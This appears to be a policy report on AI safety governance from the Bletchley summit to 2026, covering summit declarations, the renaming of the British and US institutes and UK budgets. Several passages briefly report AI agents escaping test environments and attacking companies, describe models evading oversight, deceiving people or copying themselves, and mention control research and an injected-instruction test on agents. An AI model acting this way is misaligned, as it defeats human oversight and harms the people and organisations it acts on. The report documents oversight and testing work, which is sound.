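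The idea is older than the proposal. Governments in Seoul listed monitoring incidents as something they might do together. The G7 included incident reporting in its 2023 code of conduct, and EU law requires it of companies whose models pose systemic risk. Burnham's proposal differs by asking for it from a group that includes both the United States and China.

The choice of forum is also new. Burnham chose the G20, which meets mainly to discuss the world economy, over the summit series that Britain founded. Sunak could pick his guests in 2023, but Burnham has to work with the G20's members, which include Russia and exclude Singapore, home of one of the first safety institutes. But Burnham describes the aim as a compact on "AI safety", bringing back a word that a British government removed from AISI's name less than two years earlier.

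### What the United States, China and the UN did

The American moves are the best evidence for the fourth view because the Trump administration had openly rejected the Bletchley agenda. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described these steps in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. "De facto" licensing is a fair description, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

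Two months after Mythos was announced, the administration that had rescinded Biden's order made a company withdraw models, whereas the order had only required companies to report. Loyalty to anything agreed in 2023 does not easily explain this stronger intervention.

But Washington did not fully return to the Bletchley agenda. Export controls keep technology away from foreigners, which suggests that officials cared more about national security than about losing control of a model. By August the White House had a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities, but Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House would not publish it. An unpublished framework does little to build the shared understanding of risks that governments promised at Bletchley.

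In China, the change was in language. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI progress, could threaten human survival. These warnings go further than the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed. The essay does not commit the government to a policy, but writers in a journal of this standing are unlikely to use such words without approval.

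Two other meetings are weaker evidence, because governments had planned them before the alarm. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, but the General Assembly had created the Dialogue in August 2025 and given it a broad list of subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source software and countries' unequal capacity to use AI. Frontier risk was therefore on the agenda but was not a priority. The summer's diplomacy also seems not to have brought the United States and China together, judging by the title of a July briefing from Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

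Switzerland will host the next summit in the Bletchley series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, five months before G20 leaders meet in Manchester. The Swiss organisers could use the summit to do preliminary work on Burnham's compact, or leave the subject to the G20 and keep the focus on access and adoption. The fourth view implies that if incidents like those of July continue, loss of control will get a place on the main programme, even though the last two hosts left it to specialists.

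### Whether Bletchley's institutions kept the idea alive

AISI, the institution Sunak opened in 2023, supplied much of the evidence for Britain's turn in 2026. Defenders of the first view can say it was created to do this. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised that AISI would keep Britain and the world from being "caught off guard" and "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States given access to Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings within six days of the announcement.

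Concern about loss of control also survived AISI's change of name. In a 2025 letter about the renamed institute, Kyle, then technology secretary, cited Bengio's scientific report and warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday before his announcement, but unlike Sunak in May 2023, he also had an assessment from his own officials. Without AISI, he would have had to rely on the press and the companies.

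Supporters of the fourth view can fairly reply that AISI's existence does not explain why ministers changed their emphasis in 2026. The institute was already testing models that February, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still stressing adoption and prosperity. By September Narayan was in New York with Burnham for talks in which, according to Downing Street, AI would play a dominant part. New evidence of danger is the obvious explanation for the change, although a new prime minister and the approach of Britain's G20 year may have contributed.

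The reply explains the content of the proposal less well. Many governments saw the same incidents. In Washington, similar worries led to export controls and an unpublished test framework, while Burnham proposed human control, openness and independent checks, which are much closer to the ideas of 2023. Alarm can return a leader's attention to the most capable models, but it does not determine what the leader will do about them, and in Britain AISI had a programme available.

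### A proposal is not an agreement

So far, the British revival consists of speeches, a letter and a plan. Trump has called warnings of existential danger from AI a "HOAX", though he accepts that the technology carries some risks. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". AISI's American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

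In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China to take part. Krasodomski also co-wrote the March paper on crises, which makes a compatible argument. Most of the companies that Burnham wants the compact to bind are American, and they could ignore it if the United States stayed out. If China stayed out, American officials could say that any limit on their own firms would help a rival, a fear that already makes the White House wary of such agreements.

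Britain could start by working with other countries. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. They could share test results and agree on a common form for incident reports without waiting for the United States, but they could not make an American laboratory submit one.

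Britain has also not yet adopted at home the rules it wants other countries to adopt. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Ministers can argue that national rules would achieve little while the leading developers are abroad. But if Britain already required incident reports, it could show the G20 how they work and would be in a better position to ask other governments to require them.

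Burnham's own schedule may slip. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) writes that Burnham's timeline "could shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office. The first deadline is close, since AISI has promised its proposed standards before the Miami meeting opens on 14 December. The United States will host the meeting and holds the G20 presidency until Britain takes over.

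## What the four summit declarations say about risk

If the G20 adopts Andy Burnham's compact, its members will have to agree on the wording, as governments have done for five texts at the four AI summits since 2023. Supporters of the four views read those texts differently. The word "safety" clearly became less prominent between Bletchley and New Delhi, but governments might have kept their plans for dangerous models and only described them more cheerfully. If the substance changed too, the later texts would differ from the earlier ones on who is supposed to do what.

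### Counting the words

Singh and colleagues counted references to safety in the main declaration of each summit and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. A hand count of the official texts gives nearly the same result. The table below also includes counts for other words and for the statement that ministers endorsed in Seoul. It uses the texts published by the UK Government (Bletchley), the Australian Government (Seoul), the Prime Minister of Canada (Paris) and India's Ministry of External Affairs (New Delhi). Each cell shows the number of uses, followed by the rate per 1,000 words.

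| Text | Length in words | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" | "Frontier" | "Security" | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1,135 | 15 (13.2) | 18 (15.9) | 8 (7.0) | 1 (0.9) | 1 (0.9) |
| Seoul Declaration | 682 | 12 (17.6) | 4 (5.9) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 1,771 | 25 (14.1) | 22 (12.4) | 13 (7.3) | 6 (3.4) | 0 |
| Paris Statement | about 795 | 6 (7.5) | 1 (1.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
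| New Delhi Declaration | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2.2) | 0 |

The count covers the body of each text, excluding titles, headings, closing lists of signatories and the annex to the Seoul Declaration. It includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not "safeguard", "secure" or "cybersecurity".

Numbers this small can mislead. Leaders in Seoul used "safe" and "safety" at the highest rate of all, although their summit had just dropped the word from its title. But five of their 12 uses list safety with innovation and inclusivity as one of three goals, and four more occur in the names of other things, such as the Bletchley summit and a UN resolution, which leaves three. Their use of "risk" fell by nearly two thirds from the Bletchley rate.

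The next day, ministers mentioned risk almost as often as the Bletchley signatories had, and frontier AI slightly more often. But all 13 uses of "frontier" are in the chapter on safety or the closing paragraphs, with none in the chapters on innovation and inclusivity.

The Paris Statement does not mention frontier AI. It uses "risk" only once, in reference to information integrity, meaning the reliability of news and other information. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "misuse" or "threat", and it uses "voluntary" ten times.

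Totals also depend on which documents are counted. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on Sunil Abraham's website, counts 82 uses of "safe" or "safety" in Bletchley's "major outcome documents" and 38 in Seoul's. By that measure, mentions fell by more than half in six months, while in the declarations alone the rate rose. For Paris and New Delhi, Abraham's figures for "safety", "risk" and "frontier" are identical to those in the table. The direction of the change from Bletchley to Seoul therefore depends on the choice of documents, but the later sharp fall appears in both counts.

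### Three clauses in five texts

Word counts can't distinguish a promise from a compliment. For that, it helps to follow the same three points through all the texts.

| Text | Who is responsible for dangerous models | What governments will do together about them | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Their developers | Build a shared scientific picture of the risks and cooperate on national policies | "Issues of control" |
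| Seoul Declaration | Organisations that develop or deploy them | Link their safety institutes | Not named |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Developers, with governments setting rules at home | Share test data, write testing guidelines and propose risk thresholds | Models that evade human oversight |
| Paris Statement | Nobody | Nothing specific to such models | Not named |
| New Delhi Declaration | Nobody | Nothing specific to such models | Not named |

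The Bletchley signatories said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" and named some ways to meet it, including safety testing. Leaders in Seoul shortened this to a "particular responsibility", which may just be an editing change, and noted the promises that companies had just made. Ministers then recognised a role for governments in setting up frameworks to manage frontier risks in their own countries, and in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. This was a real addition for the United States, home to most of the leading developers, but changed very little for Rwanda.

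In Paris, governments assigned no responsibility to developers and only noted the earlier commitments. In New Delhi, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". This wording leaves companies to decide which measures to take and which dangers to address.

The Paris signatories were specific about subjects other than frontier models. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, backed a network of observatories on jobs, and announced a platform for public-interest AI. Their vagueness about frontier models was therefore deliberate. They called Bletchley and Seoul "essential" to cooperation on safety, then promised to keep working on information integrity and transparency. They also wrote that AI's benefits depend on "Trust and Safety", a phrase online platforms use for their work against abuse and fake content. Information integrity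 and transparency fit that meaning of safety better than they fit Sunak's.

In the India summit's declaration, governments wrote that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, but did not name an attacker, a weapon or a target, whereas at Bletchley they had named cybersecurity and biotechnology. This wording gives little support to Singh and colleagues' view that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include AI's security implications. Governments also recognised the Trusted AI Commons. According to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), the Commons was the only concrete progress on standards, benchmarks and evaluations, and it had yet to launch publicly after the summit.

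The declarations treat loss of control less consistently than the other two risks. The Bletchley Declaration mentions "issues of control" twice, in abstract terms. Six months later, the Seoul Ministerial Statement described what the problem might look like: a model that gets round its safeguards, manipulates or deceives people, or copies and adapts itself without explicit human permission. It refers to a "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. A model that can disable its monitoring software when someone orders it to has the capability. If it does so unprompted because the software is slowing it down, it also has the propensity, which testers have to look for separately.

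The ministers at Seoul also called for more data on models with advanced "agentic capabilities". No later summit text mentions these capabilities. Models with such capabilities broke out of test environments in July 2026.

The ministers left out cyberattacks, which the Bletchley signatories had mentioned and which alarmed governments more than any other danger in 2026.

### Severe risks and thresholds in Seoul

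The ministers planned to identify the threshold at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to that point. Their two examples were the ability to evade human oversight and the ability to give non-state actors meaningful help in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. For the second, they cited the chemical and biological weapons conventions and a UN Security Council resolution. They also listed factors an assessor might weigh, including how a model tends to behave, how well its safeguards withstand attack, what larger system it is part of, and how widely people use it.

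The phrase about mitigations means that a developer could still release a model that crosses a threshold, if safeguards bring the risk back down. Suppose governments decide that the risk becomes severe once a model lets people with no laboratory training complete a step in making a pathogen that usually takes a specialist. If a model can do this when tested with its safeguards off, the developer would have to show before release that filters, monitoring or restricted access reduce the risk enough. If governments shared the threshold, a British and a Japanese institute could use the same test result to reach the same conclusion about whether a developer must provide this evidence.

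The ministers stated only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics, but put no one in charge. Computer Weekly therefore overstated the commitment when it reported at the time that the countries were going to set "red lines". The term was also too strong because a model could cross such a line and still be usable.

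This is still the closest governments have come to a rule at any of the four summits. The Bletchley signatories had used a more frightening word, "catastrophic", but no decision depended on whether a model met that description. "Severe" would have marked the models that needed extra protection. Ministers used the word eight times, but neither it nor "threshold" appears in any of the other four texts. The Paris summit ended without any proposals, and by then governments had stopped mentioning the task altogether.

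### When "safety" left the New Delhi text

The word was already missing from India's declaration 11 days before publication. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a copy that officials circulated to EU governments on 10 February, is almost identical to the version India published on 21 February. Apart from small fixes, such as correcting "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and removing a blank for the number of countries, the negotiators cut nothing and added only the names of the endorsers. A second Council note, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), dated 13 February, contains the same text.

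As in Paris, governments had settled the declaration's wording before their leaders arrived, so Michael Kratsios's speech rejecting global governance on 20 February did not change it. The one-day delay before publication brought in more signatures but no amendments.

The 10 February copy is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, and any dispute over safety had taken place by then. The names of the working groups provide some evidence of the change. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists groups on "safe and trusted AI" and "inclusion for social empowerment", while the matching headings in the declaration are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". Singh and colleagues report that the safety group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", and DGA Group reports that this became the Trusted AI Commons during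 the negotiations.

DGA Group thinks outside pressure softened some of the provisions, but does not say where the pressure came from. The United States is an obvious candidate, since its officials had reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity in the Paris text. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the programmes because it thought they duplicated work at the UN.

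The final text of the India summit declaration does not contain "safety", "inclusion", "inclusive" or "inclusivity". Negotiators appear to have removed words that were prominent at two earlier summits to get a text that everyone would sign. Replacing safety with development would not by itself explain the absence of "inclusion".

The Paris text changed slightly more in its last days. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated on 7 February, has the same safety paragraph as the final statement. The main difference is that negotiators replaced a sentence about mapping existing areas of AI governance with a promise to take note of discussions elsewhere.

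### How much the wording can prove

None of these declarations is binding. EU officials treated the New Delhi declaration as a "non-binding instrument", according to the Austrian Parliament's record of the Council paper, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The wording is therefore good evidence of what governments were willing to agree to in public, but weaker evidence of what they did afterwards.

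Each summit's host drafts the declaration, so the wording can change with the host even if no other government has changed its mind. More than eight times as many signatories endorsed the New Delhi text as the Seoul Declaration, and larger groups usually settle for vaguer language. But the size of the group cannot fully explain the change in wording, because 25 of the 27 countries whose ministers endorsed the plan for thresholds in Seoul also endorsed the New Delhi text. Any of them could have refused to sign, as Britain and the United States did in Paris.

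Lists of values also make the declarations hard to compare. In one passage of the Paris Statement, governments want AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". In a word count, the "safe" in that list counts as much as the "safety" in a Bletchley clause about testing dangerous models. The list also hides a conflict between openness and safety, since a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, which makes misuse harder to prevent. Signatories can endorse all seven adjectives without saying which should take priority when they conflict.

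A declaration can also address an idea without using the usual word for it. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* argues that safety still played a part in New Delhi and quotes the declaration's reference to "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. "Robust" covers some of what engineers mean by safety, such as a system that keeps working when it meets unusual inputs. But a model could be well protected from hackers, work reliably and still give expert help to a user who wants to make a weapon. The Seoul ministers had described that danger explicitly.

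### What each view predicts

This evidence best supports the second view, that Paris ended the safety agenda, because the texts change sharply there. Developers' responsibility, severe risks and loss of control all disappeared from the declarations between May 2024 and February 2025. This was a change of substance, because the Paris declaration no longer made anyone responsible for dealing with them. The break was not complete, since the Paris signatories still praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' promises, but governments left out both in New Delhi.

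Supporters of the first view expect the work to continue inside institutions whatever later hosts write, so the declarations are a poor test of their main claim. They can cite the Seoul ministers' statement as proof that governments built on Bletchley instead of just repeating it. Their view fits less well with the Paris and New Delhi texts, neither of which mentions the safety institutes, their network or the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. The Paris text does mention a scientific panel, but it is the one planned at the UN.

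The New Delhi declaration does not fit the third view well. If the summit had corrected an agenda that was too narrow, its declaration should cover more kinds of harm than Bletchley's. It covers fewer, although it lists more benefits and more groups of people who should receive them. The words "rights", "bias", "privacy" and "discrimination" are all missing. The Bletchley declaration mentions the first three, even though critics accused its signatories of ignoring everyday harms. The Paris declaration fits the third view better, with passages on human rights, gender equality, consumer protection and market concentration.

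On the fourth view, dangerous capabilities decide the agenda, so the declarations' language should have become sharper as models improved. It did between Bletchley and Seoul, but then softened while evidence on biological weapons and cyberattacks was growing. Britain's role is a simpler explanation that fits the whole sequence, because governments named frontier risks while Britain was host or co-host and stopped when it was neither. Supporters of the fourth view can reply that leaders respond to incidents rather than test scores, and that the worst incidents came after the New Delhi summit. The 2027 Geneva summit will be a fair test of that reply, because it will follow those incidents and Britain will not be the host.

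## Whether the renamed institutes changed their work

The first view depends less on the declarations governments signed than on what the institutes did afterwards. Between February and December 2025, the British and American institutes and the network that links them dropped "safety" from their names. If they kept doing the same work, the agenda set at Bletchley survived even though later summits neglected it. If their work also changed, supporters of the second view are right that something else survived.

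### Three new names in ten months

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed AISI at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes his promise that AISI's work "won't change" but also announces several changes. AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body. It would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech".

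Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. The institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, but Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as CIO Dive reported.

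Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he wanted CAISI both to uphold national security standards and to spare companies from them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

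The network was the last to change its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science when its members met in San Diego in early December 2025. All ten members stayed, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It probably also helped that the American member would no longer belong to a group with "safety" in its name.

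The new name describes what the members discussed in San Diego, which was mostly how to design and report tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they left open whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm.

If a model answers 80% of a set of difficult virology questions, a tester who calls it dangerous needs some reason to think that amateurs fail to make pathogens because they can't answer such questions. Without that reason, the score measures only the model's knowledge. A network devoted to measurement can report the score without settling whether the model is dangerous, which would have been much harder for a network devoted to safety.

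### What "security" means

In most branches of engineering, safety concerns accidents and security concerns attackers. Britain's 2023 definition of AI safety covered both, along with psychological and economic harm. Kyle's "security" was narrower than that definition in some respects and broader in others.

| Danger | British "safety" in 2023 | British "security" from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Central | Central |
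| Loss of control | Central | Included, though missing from the press release |
| Fraud and AI-made child sexual abuse images | Within the definition, but not a summit priority | A dedicated team |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of AISI's work | Excluded |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Part of AISI's work | Research on persuasion continues |

The criminal misuse team suggests that AISI still worked on harms other than catastrophes. Fraud, for example, doesn't require a frontier model. In Munich, Kyle described criminals who had impersonated bank officials on a live video call and stolen $25 million, and said that reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material had quadrupled in a year. These harms already have victims, and are more like the deepfakes Kamala Harris described in 2023 than anything on the main agenda at Bletchley.

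Loss of control does not fit the usual meaning of security, because there may be no human attacker. Kyle still raised it in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) said that AISI no longer appeared to be looking at AI "running amok", which was a fair reading of the press release, since the release doesn't mention this danger.

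The focus on security also makes the institute's work more secretive. Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed, and said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. There are good reasons for this, since publishing a detailed account of how a model helps with a nerve agent would be dangerous. But the governments at Bletchley, including China's, had promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Sharing results only with allies would depart further from that promise than dropping work on bias, which Sunak's officials had wanted other forums to handle anyway.

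The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of its findings. It reports on its website that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

### The critics and Kyle's answer

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to consider bias and discrimination a priority, and that it was unclear who would deal with the harms AISI was dropping. Sunak had asked AISI to study societal effects, and the institute had invited grant applications on subjects such as bias in AI used by transport and emergency services.

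Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, worried instead that AISI would examine frontier models superficially and give them a "clean chit before they are ready". Khlaaf saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. Khlaaf argued that such models have security weaknesses of their own and that an adversary could extract sensitive training data from them, and wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships.

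Kyle dealt with some of this in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, ten days after the renaming. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or checking that systems are fit for use. He said the defence laboratory's role was to help assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons.

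The letter is a partial answer to Birtwistle. A fund for new tools is useful, but it does not replace a team of government scientists who can examine the leading models before release. On Khlaaf's first point, Kyle described research into what models can do, which is different from approving them for military use. He did not address independence from industry. On the day he renamed AISI, he announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to explore the use of AI in public services. Another part of the government, the Sovereign AI unit, negotiated the agreement, so AISI's testers did not have to act as Anthropic's business partners, although their minister did.

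### AISI before and after February 2025

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". The tests AISI published before the renaming mostly support him. In November 2024 the British and American institutes reported on a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and how well its safeguards worked, but did not test it for bias.

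AISI's stated purpose has changed little. In 2023 the government asked it to evaluate advanced models, do basic research on safety, and exchange information with others. In 2026 the renamed AI Security Institute said it tests leading systems before their release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and researches solutions, including through more than £15 million in grants. It still says that governments must ensure advanced AI is "safe, secure and beneficial".

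AISI appears to have kept working on loss of control after it was renamed. The research agenda it published three months later, in May 2025, included work on autonomous systems, alignment and control. Control research looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators, for example by having a second, trusted model check its output. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research.

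The societal work shrank but did not disappear. AISI ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. Mass persuasion is relevant to hostile propaganda, so this research survived under "security", but research on biased hiring software could not.

AISI has also grown. Its London office had a little over 30 technical staff in May 2024. By October 2026, AISI had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, and notes that institutes and independent evaluators abroad use Inspect, its free testing software.

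The cyber test AISI reported on 1 December 2026 is a good example of its current work. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers let a model attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range modelled on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weakness, so a model has to find an unintended one.

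OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cyber test Zero Energy in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AI Security Institute [AISI], *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These runs therefore show what the models can do against a hardened but unattended network, which is a weaker result than breaking into a company whose staff are watching.

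Tests like this make the distinction between safety and security less important. A criminal could use the ability to break into Zero Energy, and so could an agent acting without instructions, like the ones that attacked companies in July 2026. AISI doesn't need to know who will start an attack to measure whether a model can carry one out. Finding out whether a model would attack unprompted takes separate research, and the directors' letter to Andy Burnham in November shows that they still treat that as part of their job.

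On this record, Kyle's claim was mostly true of the two dangers Sunak had chosen but false of the wider subjects AISI had also taken on. AISI is therefore evidence for the first view if that view concerns the agenda of the Bletchley summit rather than everything Britain then called AI safety.

### The October 2026 Budget

The chancellor, John Healey, gave AISI another £120 million in the Budget of 28 October 2026, more than the £100 million that was meant to last the institute until 2030. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will pay for testing, research and technical standards, and help to build a "shared scientific understanding", which is almost the wording used at Bletchley. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, adds the National Agentic Security Unit and cyber security for public services, neither of which the Treasury had included in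 its announcement four days earlier.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
| AISI | £120 million | Testing, research and standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents in cyber defence |
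| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls |
| Public services | £24 million | Cyber security for hospitals, schools and councils |

These items total £479 million, of which AISI receives a quarter. Most of the rest will be spent on defending the country against AI built by others, which Sunak's government barely discussed at Bletchley. The new agentic unit is the clearest sign that ministers now treat loss of control as a security matter, because it deals with systems that have escaped their limits, whether or not a criminal is responsible. None of the six items funds work on bias.

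Khlaaf's concern about industry partnerships also applies here. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is putting in £100 million. AISI is separate from the laboratory, but the government will be accepting a large contribution from two companies whose products it tests for biological risk.

### What became of the American institute

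CAISI stayed within NIST and kept testing for misuse. Lutnick wanted it to evaluate AI systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad" for vulnerabilities and threats, and to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. He kept companies' cooperation voluntary, as it had been under Biden, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute examine major new models before and after release.

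Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. The international scientific report had treated loss of control as a future danger, so this focus made it easy for CAISI to postpone work on it.

The larger change was a new interest in foreign competitors. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. In one test, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents were working with. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. This is useful safety information for anyone choosing a model. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist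 Party narratives. Lutnick presented the evaluation's findings as a warning against relying on foreign AI.

Kyle also wanted AISI to test models from every country, but he took AISI out of arguments about speech. CAISI's political test is in some tension with Lutnick's complaint about censorship, though telling buyers what a model is likely to repeat is not the same as forbidding it. The test also gave CAISI a commercial role that AISI does not have, since a poor result for a Chinese model helps American firms sell theirs.

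The case that renaming changed an institute's work is stronger in Washington than in London. CAISI kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but it was also given the job of promoting American technology and, at least on paper, no longer works on the danger that had most worried Sunak. By February 2026 it was running the standards programme for AI agents that Michael Kratsios's delegation promoted in New Delhi. It has since taken a longer name, but its budget is about the same as it was under Biden.

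### A tester that companies can turn away

AISI still has no legal power to access models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The request was meant to ensure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

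The Trump administration reversed the request 17 days after it became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, described the reversal as a softer line on international safety work. The next day, 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. Even a 17-day delay is long enough for a company to release a model that AISI has never seen, because new models appear every few weeks.

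In a speech that day, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors, in 1833. He used this to argue for expert institutions such as AISI. But the factory inspectors had the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has no such right, though it has far more expertise than they had. Narayan's call for developers not to release a system if they "cannot adequately control the risks" was therefore a request.

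He did promise to "legislate wherever necessary". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. They would also look at how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. AISI could learn from such reports what has gone wrong, but they would not give it a model to test. Kyle had gone further in November 2024, when he planned a law that would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence. The government still has not introduced a dedicated AI law.

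A law would need a penalty that American companies took seriously. The obvious one is to keep untested models off the British market, but Kyle promised in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access". That penalty might also fail if the White House told a company not to cooperate, and it would not cover models that companies use only internally, although some of the incidents of 2026 began with such models. Legal powers would therefore help more in an ordinary dispute with a reluctant developer than in a dispute with Washington.

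Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI depend less on early access. They want it to help British firms become trusted evaluators, and to develop ways to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents have done. They acknowledge that supporting a domestic industry would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, which would be a bigger change than the renaming.

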